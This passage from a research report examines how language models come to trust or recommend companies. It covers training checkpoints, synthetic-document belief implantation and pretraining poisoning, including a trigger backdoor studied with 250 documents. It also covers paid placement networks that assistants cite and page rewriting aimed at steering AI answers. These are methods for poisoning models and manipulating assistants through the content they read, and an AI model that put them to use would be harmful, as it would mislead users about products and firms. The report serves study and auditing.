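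To find out where this happens, Parikh used three open models whose developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Pretraining on web text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to respond to questions. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the better one. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good answers.

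The base models already linked certain brands to advice. One of them, Tulu, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Across the 16 categories in which the models recommended a different brand from the one they named, advice phrasing made the recommended brand more likely in 7 to 10, depending on the base model, and less likely in at most one.

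Parikh then gave every checkpoint a short list and measured the probability that it would pick the new favorite over the market leader. Fine-tuning on example answers barely changed that probability, but preference training raised it in all three models.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | Change from preference training (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
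| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Oddly, the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh found that in 260,000 pairs of answers for OLMo 3, the new favorite was the first brand named in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. Preference training also changed choices unrelated to brands. OLMo 3 7B chose pesto as a sauce 5 percent of the time as a base model and 67 percent after preference training, mostly in place of ketchup.

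Parikh suspects that the models that rate training answers pass on their own brand preferences. For Tulu, where GPT-4o rated the answers, preference training moved picks toward the brands GPT-4o prefers by 8 points, with an interval of 2 to 14. But Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, and a similar test on the OLMo models found no clear effect. All three models also come from one lab. When OLMo 3 7B wrote out its answers, its picks moved only during reinforcement learning.

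So how favorably a model rates a company can change during a training stage that includes almost no text about that company. This weakens the case for blaming affiliate pages whenever a model is too enthusiastic, and it means that counting web mentions may be a poor way to predict recommendations.

The study doesn't rule out affiliate pages as a source of the belief, though. The base models must have learned from web text which brands go with "I recommend", and affiliates write a great deal of text in that style. Parikh did not examine who wrote the text the models learned from. The study also covers well-known brands and matters of taste. People can lose their savings by choosing the wrong investment firm, but not by buying the wrong running shoes, and questions about an obscure firm are more likely to fall into a data void.

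### Counting mentions in open training data

The easiest way to trace a belief is to search an open corpus for the company's name. An investigator can read a sample of the matching pages, estimate what share is reassurance content, and repeat this for many companies to check whether those with a larger share tend to have higher trust ratings.

Counting is most useful for ruling out explanations. If the corpus never mentions a company, affiliate reviews of that company can't have shaped the model's opinion of it. Parikh's count likewise ruled out the idea that preference training had taught the models those brands by example, although there could still be indirect hints elsewhere in the data.

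A correlation is much weaker evidence because, as with the matched pairs, heavily promoted companies may differ from the rest in other ways. The method also requires the training data, which the big commercial developers don't publish.

Without access to the training data, researchers can easily attribute too much to it. In *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, Huang, Situ and Ye (2026) gave the same English queries to three Chinese and three international models. The Chinese models mentioned brands in 88.9 percent of answers and the international ones in 58.3 percent, a gap the researchers attribute to the geography of the training data. But they inferred what was in that data from the models' answers. The models also differ in their later training, and one of the international models had web search. In the paper's main example, the Chinese models often mention a collaboration platform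 called Zhizibianjie, which the international models never mention. The three researchers work for a consultancy that uses the same name, and they recommend that brands spend 18 months building content for AI models to find.

### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a belief appeared. If a company's trust rating is already high in the base model, the investigator should look at the web text. If the rating jumps during preference training, the web text is less likely to be the cause.

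A model's answer can change suddenly during training. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers further trained models on false facts and tested them along the way. A model that had correctly answered "puck" would switch to "ball" between one checkpoint and the next, with little drift beforehand. When the training text consisted entirely of the false material, a shift was visible after roughly 100,000 tokens. An investigator with only a few widely spaced checkpoints could therefore miss the moment of change.

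Finding when the model picked up the belief doesn't identify the page it came from. Each batch of training text mixes thousands of subjects, and a change that looks sudden may have been building up undetected for a long time. Checkpoints can narrow the search to a stage of training, but to narrow it further, the investigator has to change the training text.

### Training on invented documents

Researchers can plant a belief in a model on purpose to study what training is needed to produce it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which some false claim is taken as true. Researchers then train an existing model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. Anthropic described a version of the method in April 2025.

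Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (weights). For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

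The researchers then tested for the belief indirectly, for example by asking the model for the code of a smart oven. They also told the model that it had just learned something false, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Most of the beliefs held up, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity. The model dropped claims much more easily when the researchers put them in the prompt instead. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same difference, even in models specially trained to accept facts from a prompt. Users may therefore find it harder to argue a model out of a belief it learned in training than one it has just read.

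The claim "This company pays its refunds" doesn't conflict with a model's general knowledge, so it should be among the easier claims to implant. Slocum and colleagues found that a belief typically took hold after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set worked nearly as well. Varying the documents made little difference to a model's answers to direct questions but a large difference to its answers to indirect ones. If affiliate pages work the same way, their repetitiveness would not stop a model from answering "legit" when asked about a company, but the belief might affect its other advice less.

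To test whether reassurance content changes what a model believes, an investigator could invent a company and train several copies of one model on different documents about it. The first copy trains on affiliate-style reviews. The second trains on neutral articles with the same facts about price, features and refunds, so that any difference between the two comes from the praise. The third trains on the affiliate-style reviews with a commission notice added at the top. The investigator also asks each copy about a second invented company that appears in none of the documents, to check whether training has made the model more likely to describe any company as trustworthy.

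Such an experiment can prove that this kind of text raises trust, but not how much the real web has done so, because thousands of documents about one subject at the very end of training are far more concentrated exposure than any start-up's affiliates could produce. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the implanted subject inside models trained this way. Mixing in unrelated text reduced those signs but also changed how well the models learned the false claim. Trust is also partly a value judgment, and Slocum and colleagues planted only factual claims.

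### Planting brand preferences from the start

A more realistic test mixes the planted text into pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote short dialogues that were always favorable to one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and made them 0.1 percent of the training text. The models still favored the promoted products after fine-tuning and preference training.

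The experiment by Graf and colleagues is closer to the question here because it also varied the amount of planted text and the size of the model. They wrote short texts that favored one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points this rate rose above a clean model's, which was always between 51 and 57 percent.

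| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.001% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Pretraining can clearly teach a brand preference, but fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed most of it in the larger models. With only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, a rise of two or three points may be noise. The loss is hard to reconcile with the persistence that Zhang and colleagues reported. The two teams used different data for the later training, which could explain the disagreement, but these results don't show which study is the better guide to a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

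The base-model columns also leave open whether the effect depends on the share of planted text or the amount. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at 0.001 percent the smallest model's training data contained about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest's about 520,000. The same share moved the largest model nearly four times as far. Model size and the amount of planted text grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the share is what counts, 0.001 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 million tokens, or 200,000 pages of 500 tokens each. If the amount is what counts, 520,000 tokens is only about 1,000 such pages, which the affiliates of a popular product could plausibly write.

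### A hidden trigger is not an opinion

People who worry about small amounts of planted text often cite the figure of 250 documents, which comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models on text that included documents where a trigger phrase was always followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

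This is strong evidence that the number of documents can matter more than their share of the training text, but for a different kind of learning. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it, and the model behaves normally whenever the phrase is absent. An opinion about a real company has to persist despite everything else in the training text about that company, and it has to show in answers to ordinary questions from any user. There is no reason to think that 250 favorable reviews would change a model's answers about Nike.

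But the name of a brand-new company is a little like a trigger phrase, because it is a rare string of letters and at first the only text around it may be promotional. If the 250-document result applies to opinions at all, it probably applies to opinions about new companies. Souly and colleagues did not test opinions, or whether the gibberish would persist through the later stages of training. In a related experiment, though, a trigger that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

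### Source labels and disclosures in training text

A model that learned from a page might still discount it if the text revealed who wrote it and why. One reason to expect this is that knowing the publisher helps a model predict what a page will claim. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggesting that models may learn to trust sources that have been reliable in their training text.

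In their own test, the researchers rewrote their invented documents so that the claims came from famous institutions, from believable fictional ones, or from nobody in particular, and the models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on a few measures. The source may have mattered little because the documents all agreed with each other. A model can learn that a source is unreliable only if other text contradicts that source, and none of the new documents did. The researchers varied the source's prestige but not its motive, so the result is little evidence about the effect of commission notices.

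A label at the top of a document can affect what a model does with the rest. Slocum and colleagues began every invented document with the same short tag and mixed in ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. A commission notice near the top of an affiliate review might similarly lead a model to associate the praise with pages that carry such notices. The third copy in the invented-company experiment would test this.

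Web addresses are another possible label. Wettig and colleagues mention that Gao and colleagues (2025) improved a model's performance by telling it during pretraining which domain each text came from. That doesn't show that the model judged sources better, but an investigator could easily test this by pretraining one model with the web address above every page and another without it. The first model would then rate a company after reading the same review under an affiliate's address and under a consumer organization's. If its rating doesn't change, it has learned nothing about motive from the address.

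Affiliate links are the best clue that a review earns a commission, but ordinary training text often lacks them because cleaning programs discard links when they turn pages into plain text. A notice in the body of the article may survive. Without one, a page that had affiliate links looks just like an independent review.

### Removing the pages and retraining

The cleanest way to test whether a belief was learned in training is to retrain the model without the reassurance content, as the definition of skew requires. None of the studies above did this for affiliate pages. Wettig and colleagues came closest. They changed the mix of page types in their corpus and trained new models with about a billion parameters on the results. One of their best mixes left out nearly all spam and user reviews and halved the share of product pages. But they tested the models on general knowledge and reasoning,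 so their results don't show whether the change affected the models' trust in companies.

Their procedure could be adapted fairly easily. The investigator would first have to find the affiliate pages, which means going back to the original crawl, where the links are still intact. Then the investigator would prepare three versions of the training text:

- In the first, other random pages replace all affiliate pages.
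- In the second, the affiliate pages stay, and random pages replace an equal amount of other text on the same topics and in the same formats. This controls for the effect of swapping text as such.
- In the third, neutral rewrites replace the affiliate pages and keep their facts about prices and features, so that the model loses the praise but not the information.

Every model then goes through the same fine-tuning and preference training, because the effect may fade during these stages. A model of this size can't discuss a refund policy sensibly, so a better measure is how often it assigns a higher probability to a favorable sentence about a company than to an unfavorable one. The results might look like these invented scores, in percent.

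| Companies tested | Affiliate pages kept | Affiliate pages removed | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many affiliate pages | 63 | 57 | +6 |
| Few affiliate pages | 55 | 53 | +2 |
| Invented, so none | 50 | 48 | +2 |

The model was trained on no text about the invented companies, so their 2 points would come from a general habit of answering "legit", as the conjecture about "scam or legit?" articles predicts. The other 4 points in the first row would come from praise of those specific companies. If the models trained on neutral rewrites also scored 57 on the first group, all 6 points would be due to the praise rather than the lost facts.

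Each version would need several training runs, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting points can differ by a few points by chance. As with the matched pairs, asking each model more questions doesn't fix that. Five runs of each of the three versions would make 15 in all. Wettig and colleagues needed 183 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each of their runs, so the pretraining would take about 2,700 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $8,000, which is well within a university group's budget.

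Applying the answer to the assistants people use is harder, because those models are far larger and train on much more text, with filters that outsiders can't inspect. A clear skew in the small models would be good evidence that affiliate pages can raise trust through pretraining under realistic conditions. A null result would be less informative, because a billion-parameter model may be too small to retain much about obscure companies.

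## Tracing who produced the pages an AI answer cites

If a model rates a company higher with web search on than with it off, the pages it retrieved are a likely cause. These pages are easier to examine than training data because most assistants link to at least some of their sources. An investigator can open each linked page, find out who published it, and check whether that publisher benefits when readers trust the company.

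### From an answer to a publisher

The investigator starts by collecting answers to the same repeated questions that measure trust, with web search turned on. Typing the questions into the assistant's website is better than sending them through its programming interface (API), because the two can give different answers. For this reason, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, had a program type 712 questions into the websites of four assistants. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 percent of Grok's answers and 38 percent of Gemini's cited no website, which leaves the investigator nothing to trace in those answers.

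The next step is to save the cited pages, preferably the same day, before they change or disappear. Some links also don't show where they lead. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined 131,514 citations from answers about 66 brands. Nearly all of Gemini's went through a Google redirect address, so an automatic classifier had labeled only one of about 23,000 Gemini citations as a company's own website. After Żatuchin substituted the real destinations, the number rose to 1,477.

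The investigator then has to identify each page's publisher, and the web address is only a rough guide. A site with a brand's name in its address may belong to somebody else, and a subsidiary's site may not mention the parent company. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier estimate of how many cited sites the brands owned because nobody could reproduce the matching rule behind it. On a platform where anyone can post, the publisher is the account holder, so the platform's name is little help in identifying who wrote the page.

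Last comes the search for a commercial tie between the publisher and the company.

| Possible tie | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The publisher sells the product | Ownership details, terms of service, the list's own first place |
| The publisher earns commission | Affiliate codes in the links, a commission notice |
| The company paid for the article | A sponsorship label, the same text under other accounts |
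| An agency arranged the mention | The agency's client list, other clients' blogs that praise the same company |

Finding no tie doesn't show that a page is independent, since many placements have no label. It seems best to record "unknown" as a separate result and expect it to be common. The list of cited pages is also incomplete. As Żatuchin points out, an assistant can retrieve pages without citing them, or attach citations after determining its answer.

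### Why a faithful citation proves little

Most checks of AI citations test whether the cited page supports the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) did this for the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. The researchers split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages its summary cited. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims. The rest were counted as missing from the pages or conflicting with them, but the true failure rate could be as low as 5 percent because the researchers didn't read cited social media posts.

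A planted page passes this kind of check easily. Suppose an assistant writes that WebinarClonesAI honors its refunds and cites the "Scam or Legit?" article from earlier. The article does make that claim, so the citation is faithful, but the reader still doesn't know whether the company honors refunds. An assistant that summarizes promotional pages very accurately will get an excellent score. Xu and colleagues found that a summary's faithfulness to its sources was largely independent of their credibility.

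### A network found by buying from it

Undisclosed payments are the hardest ties to find. To trace such payments, Tang and colleagues invented a company and ordered two articles about it from a GEO vendor. Because they had paid for the articles, they knew these were placements and could see which accounts had published them. They then searched those accounts for the names of other clients, and found more accounts that posted about the same clients in a coordinated way.

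This led them to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, which the search company Baidu runs; and 360kuai, which belongs to Baidu's rival Qihoo 360. They analyzed 1,985 of the accounts and inferred that 466,357 of those accounts' articles were placements.

Both figures are estimates, though they are convincing as a rough measure of scale. Only the two ordered articles are known to have been paid for. A human checker agreed with the researchers' labels on 89 percent of 153 articles, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.52). In a small test, the rule for recognizing network accounts wrongly accepted five of seven ordinary accounts, but the search probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have reached.

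These accounts have a median of 9 followers on Bilibili, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets the researchers came across. Many of the accounts have names that sound like news outlets or experts, and they mix placements with reposted news. One account with three followers had published 915 placements for 44 clients, and the AI search engine Metaso cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network depends on search engines and assistants to find its articles. That conclusion fits Bilibili better than Baijiahao, where the median network account has thousands of followers.

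Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that it mostly promoted gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. In this network, 96 percent of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and exam courses. This figure covers only clients the researchers could identify, and just 11 percent of all placements name one in the title. The ordinary goods and services also include liver pills, consumer loans and stock tips, where a bad recommendation can do serious harm.

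### How many cited pages came from the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put ten questions to nine assistants, usually three times each. In one question, they asked for a good GEO vendor. In the other nine, they asked for recommendations in categories where the network has clients, for example which brand of liver pill is good. The answers to those nine questions cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could open.

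The researchers had to allow for copying when deciding which pages came from the network. About half of the Bilibili placements that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title did so within an hour, and copies also appeared on sites outside the three platforms. The researchers therefore used three definitions, each of which includes all the pages that meet the previous one.

| Level | A page counts if | Share of cited pages | Main weakness |
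|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A known network account is its author | 4.5% (about 71) | Misses copies on other sites |
| Extended | Its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% (about 114) | Misses copies with new titles |
| Broad | It mentions the client anywhere | 20% (about 316) | Includes genuine coverage |

The 20 percent figure is therefore not the share of paid pages, since a newspaper article that criticized the client would count toward it. Even the lower levels contain a few errors, and removing genuine news outlets and false matches cuts them to 3.9 and 5.8 percent.

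The averages also hide large differences between assistants.

| Assistant | Cited pages | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 338 | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 76 | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 164 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 134 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 439 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 178 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 76 | 0% | 5% | 13% |
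| Google AI Overviews | 160 | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 108 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Wenxin accounts for about 61 of the 71 pages in the strict count, or 18 percent of its 338 pages. Without it, the strict share would be about 1 percent. Wenxin's share is probably high because Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, the platform that supplied 27 percent of Wenxin's citations. Of the accounts that had placed articles for the clients in question, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Publishing on a platform that an assistant already draws on seems to matter far more than the number of accounts.

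Tang and colleagues write that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles. For ChatGPT, all the evidence is at the broad level, so ChatGPT may have cited only independent coverage. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using GPT-4o models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old by October 2026. They could not test Doubao, one of China's most widely used assistants, because it blocks access from abroad.

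### "One king and four queens"

One of the network's clients is a bicycle brand that Tang and colleagues leave unnamed. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements that mentioned the brand. Many of these placements ranked road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. The brand or the hierarchy appeared in the titles of 51 of the 98 references behind its answers. That would look to a reader like wide agreement among sources.

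The researchers then compared two of the cited pages, one by a network account on Baijiahao and the other on PCauto, a site outside the platforms they had mapped. The pages shared a passage of 2,630 characters. Wenxin cited both pages in one run and only the PCauto page in the other, so an investigator who checked only the authors would have found no link to the network in that answer. The shared text doesn't show who copied whom, or which page supplied the claim.

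The other assistants answered differently. Gemini repeated the claim from a network article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews named an established rival instead and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

### How often answers named the clients

A cited page may not affect the advice, so Tang and colleagues also counted how often answers named the network's clients. They chose 14 lesser-known clients with long-running campaigns and asked one recommendation question for each, such as which air conditioner or exam course to buy. For comparison, they picked from each category a leading brand that the network doesn't promote. Eight assistants gave 334 usable answers, which named the client 52 percent of the time and the leading brand 68 percent of the time.

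Nobody knows how often the answers would have named these little-known brands without the paid placements, so the result may be less impressive than it looks. There is no comparison with similar brands that didn't buy placements, and some of the clients get independent coverage. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain because there were only 14 questions. The 95 percent interval for the client's rate minus the leader's runs from −37 to +7 percentage points.

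Answers named the client at least 79 percent of the time in five categories, but at most 17 percent of the time in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers could not explain the difference.

The number of placements doesn't explain it. Among the 14 clients, those that published more were named slightly less often, though the correlation (−0.26) could easily be chance. The researchers then tested 40 other clients, sorted into four groups by how much they published. Answers named clients in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases across the four groups, with no overall correlation between how much clients published and how often they were named.

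This is evidence against the idea that each extra article leads to more recommendations, but it doesn't show that placements are useless. A few articles in the right place might be enough, or clients that assistants don't recommend might respond by buying more articles. An answer was much more likely to name a client when one of its cited pages did (59 percent, against 15 percent otherwise), but that may be partly because assistants search for pages about brands they are already going to recommend.

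GEO vendors also use the network to advertise themselves. When the assistants were asked which GEO vendor is good, 21 of their 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes.

### Asking whether a client can be trusted

Recommendation questions test whether a brand gets onto a list. Two other questions in the study come closer to testing trust, because they ask whether a particular client is reliable. Tang and colleagues collected 25 answers about each of these clients, one of which sells stock-market advice and the other face masks.

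The network had published articles defending both companies. The assistants cited at least one of these articles in nine of the 50 answers (18 percent), five about the stock adviser and four about the face masks. Yet 19 of the 25 answers about the stock adviser mentioned that a regulator had penalized it.

This is probably the most encouraging result in the study. A worried customer who asked about the adviser by name would usually have learned the most important fact on the public record about it, despite the paid articles written to calm such worries.

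But this result comes from one company, and six of the 25 answers did not mention the penalty. The researchers counted words such as "fine" and "warning letter", so an answer could mention the penalty and still call the firm reliable. The adviser also had a regulatory record to find. A new firm that no regulator has examined is closer to a data void, so articles defending it might have little competition.

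Someone who asks "Which stock advisers are reliable?" doesn't yet have a name to check, unlike someone asking about a particular firm. It would be useful to count how many answers to the general question mention the penalty when they recommend the penalized firm. If few do, the assistant is leaving out relevant information available to it when the customer is choosing an adviser.

### What Western assistants cite

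The network publishes in Chinese on Chinese platforms, and Western assistants may draw on different kinds of sites. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 12.9 percent of citations go to companies' official sites. News sites, industry portals, social media and independent creators together account for about 69 percent.

Most citations go to company sites in data from Ranqo, a firm that sells tracking of how AI answers present brands. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, counted 149,912 citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between March and May 2026. Only 2.9 percent went to the tracked brand's own site, while 75.2 percent went to other companies' sites, including competitors' sites. If this holds more widely, the publisher's interest is often easier to see in the West, because the page is on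 the website of a company that sells something similar. These "third-party" pages are not neutral, because a competitor's comparison is reassurance content about the competitor.

The 2.9 percent depends heavily on the questions, most of which didn't name the brand. Żatuchin used questions about particular brands and found that 17.6 percent of citations went to sites associated with those brands. Neither study checked the remaining pages for payments, so the other 82.4 percent of Żatuchin's citations may not all be independent coverage.

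Academic audits of Western assistants are broader but rarely look for commercial ties. Zhang and colleagues collected results for 55,936 queries from six AI search engines and from the first pages of Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. Of the domains they found, 37 percent appeared only in the AI engines' citations, so an investigator can't use Google's first page as a substitute for an assistant's sources. The AI engines other than ChatGPT also tended to cite less popular sites. But a little-visited site may be a content farm or an excellent specialist site, and the researchers leave the effect of commercial incentives to future work.

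Xu and colleagues found something similar within Google. In March and April 2026, 29.8 percent of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. These sources averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, slightly higher than the 0.724 average for cited sources that did appear there.

That finding is weak evidence about shopping advice. The researchers used trending queries, half of them about sports, and only 23 of the 7,583 AI Overviews were about shopping. Their credibility scores were designed for news sites and covered only 60 percent of the cited pages. The pages without a score were mostly on social platforms and brands' own sites, where an investigator would most want to look for reassurance content.

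To estimate how many cited pages were machine-written, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 19,154 pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram classified about 16 percent as AI-generated, with rates from 7.3 percent for pages cited by ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for those cited by Copilot. The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed 31 percent of articles in a test on sites known for machine-written news.

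AI-generated text is a poor indicator of commercial motive, though. The questions were about politics, health and the environment, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites. Content farms can publish AI text, but affiliates can also write their pages without AI.

### How common self-ranking lists are

Self-ranking lists are the easiest reassurance content to count because the publisher and the winner are the same company. Most of the counts come from firms that sell marketing tools, and these firms use different denominators.

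Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, reports a study in which the SEO company Ahrefs gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, products or agencies. Blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8 percent of the cited pages, and most of these posts were on sites other than the recommended company's. For 34 percent of software prompts, 17 percent of agency prompts and 4 percent of product prompts, ChatGPT cited a list published by a company it recommended. The share was lowest for products because few manufacturers publish lists that include their rivals.

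These lists are also common in ordinary search. Allsopp found at least one self-ranking list in 67.6 percent of 250 Google searches for the best software of some type. He concludes that software companies and agencies should publish such lists, advice that probably appeals to Ahrefs' customers.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), from the tracking company Peec AI, followed 232,000 citations of lists in AI answers to software questions over the 12 weeks up to February 2026. About 11 percent went to lists in which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was 3.6 percent for ChatGPT and about 10 percent for Google AI Mode and Perplexity, with no sign of a lasting fall.

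Wells describes this as about one in ten citations in AI search, but the data contain only citations of lists. Kumar found that ranked lists made up 21 percent of all citations. Combining the two gives a very rough estimate for all cited pages:

*0.21 × 0.11 ≈ 0.023, or about 2 percent*

The same calculation for ChatGPT, with Allsopp's 43.8 percent and Wells's 3.6 percent, gives 1.6 percent. These studies used different questions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It can still be consistent with Allsopp's finding that a third of software prompts led to such a list, because his study collected about 35 links per prompt. Even if only 1.6 percent of links are self-ranking lists, many answers will include one.

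Wells's count is too broad in that it includes lists that rank the publisher's product fourth. It also misses any list that an agency placed on somebody else's site. The network that Tang and colleagues found would score close to zero on this measure, because its accounts promote their clients rather than themselves.

Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that citations of lists fell by 30 percent in a month, based on more than two million citations. This finding and Wells's could both be right, despite seeming to conflict, if assistants cite fewer lists overall while the self-ranking share of those lists stays the same. Wells took the 1,000 most-retrieved lists every week, so that sample would not show a fall in the total number of cited lists.

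A self-ranking list can also help its publisher's rivals. Ray argues in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google may treat a small company's list as a vote for the competitors on it. According to SEO Day's *Self-promo listicles*, Ray found 323 citations of self-ranking lists in 80 AI Overviews about business software. In 224 of these, or 69 percent, the answer did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

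## Testing whether promotional pages change the answer

An assistant can cite a paid article and recommend the client even if the article made no difference. The recommendation may come from the model's training or from other pages that praise the client. To find out whether the article changed the answer, an investigator has to add, rewrite or remove it, keep everything else the same, and ask again.

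Answers also vary by chance. Jack and colleagues found this when they repeated questions word for word. A single before-and-after comparison therefore proves little, because a real brand that appears after the investigator adds a page might have appeared anyway. Many experimenters avoid this problem by promoting an invented brand, which would almost never appear in an answer by chance.

A promotional page has to get through several stages to influence a reader:

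1. A search engine indexes the page.
2. A search for the user's question retrieves it.
3. The assistant keeps the relevant passage when it cuts the results down to what the model will read.
4. The answer cites the page.
5. The answer follows the page, for example by recommending the product.

A model can repeat a claim without citing its source, so a page can influence an answer without passing the fourth stage. It must still pass the other four, and a page that passes each of them half the time influences about 6 percent of answers (0.5⁴). An experiment that gives the page directly to the model skips the first three stages, so it will usually overestimate how much a publisher could influence answers.

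### Rewriting a page the model already has

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced the term GEO in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. They gave a model a question and a fixed set of web pages, rewrote one page, and compared the answers. Their main measure of visibility was the share of the answer's words in sentences citing the page, with more weight for sentences near the top. The best rewriting methods, such as adding quotations or statistics, raised this share by up to 40 percent in relative terms, so a page with a 20 percent share would rise to at most 28 percent.

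Later research found much smaller gains. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind are largely ineffective, and that moving a page higher in the list the model reads works significantly better than rewriting the page. The gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the methods, because they were competing for space in the same answers. So an agency's result for its first client may not last once that client's rivals hire agencies too.

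These experiments left out retrieval, so they could not show whether a search would still find the rewritten page. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system over 171,003 web pages. A keyword search picks 100 passages, then a model re-sorts them and passes the best ten to GPT-5-mini, which writes an answer with citations. For each question, the researchers randomly chose one page that had reached the last step, had a model rewrite it without seeing the question, and ran the search again.

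The table shows the percentage of test pages that passed each stage. The middle three rows are averages over ten rewriting methods.

| Version of the page | In the top 20 search results | In the top 10 after re-sorting | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 100 | 50 |
| Main text rewritten | 53 | 84 | 47 |
| Title, headings and other labels rewritten | 71 | 83 | 52 |
| Both rewritten | 67 | 75 | 48 |
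| Rewritten with each stage in mind | 75 | 80 | 58 |

On average, rewriting the main text made a page slightly less likely to be cited. One reason is that some methods swapped ordinary words for rarer ones, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping", which keyword search then failed to match. The average loss at the first stage was 9 percent with keyword search and 2 percent with a search method that compares meanings.

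The fall from 100 to 84 percent also partly reflects how the researchers chose their test pages. Every page started in the top ten, so rewriting could push pages out but not bring any in. Including pages that started in fifteenth place would have been fairer to the rewriting methods.

Shopping was the only one of nine subject areas in which all ten methods reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organized for customers, and that the rewrites did not suit casual questions such as "gift ideas for my friend". The 40 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to shopping advice.

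### Mentioning a brand once

Rewriting a page changes how much of it an answer uses, but for reassurance content it matters more whether the page can get a company recommended. To test this, Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention one of 60 invented brands without praising it. They then asked questions that did not name the brand. A search picked ten passages from the collection, and five models wrote answers from them.

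The results below are for brands in the same subject area as the article and use the most successful of three ways of writing the sentence. A narrow question asks about something the article covers closely, and a broad question could apply to many articles. The ranges cover the five models.

| Question | Search retrieved the mention | Answer named the brand | Answer recommended the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
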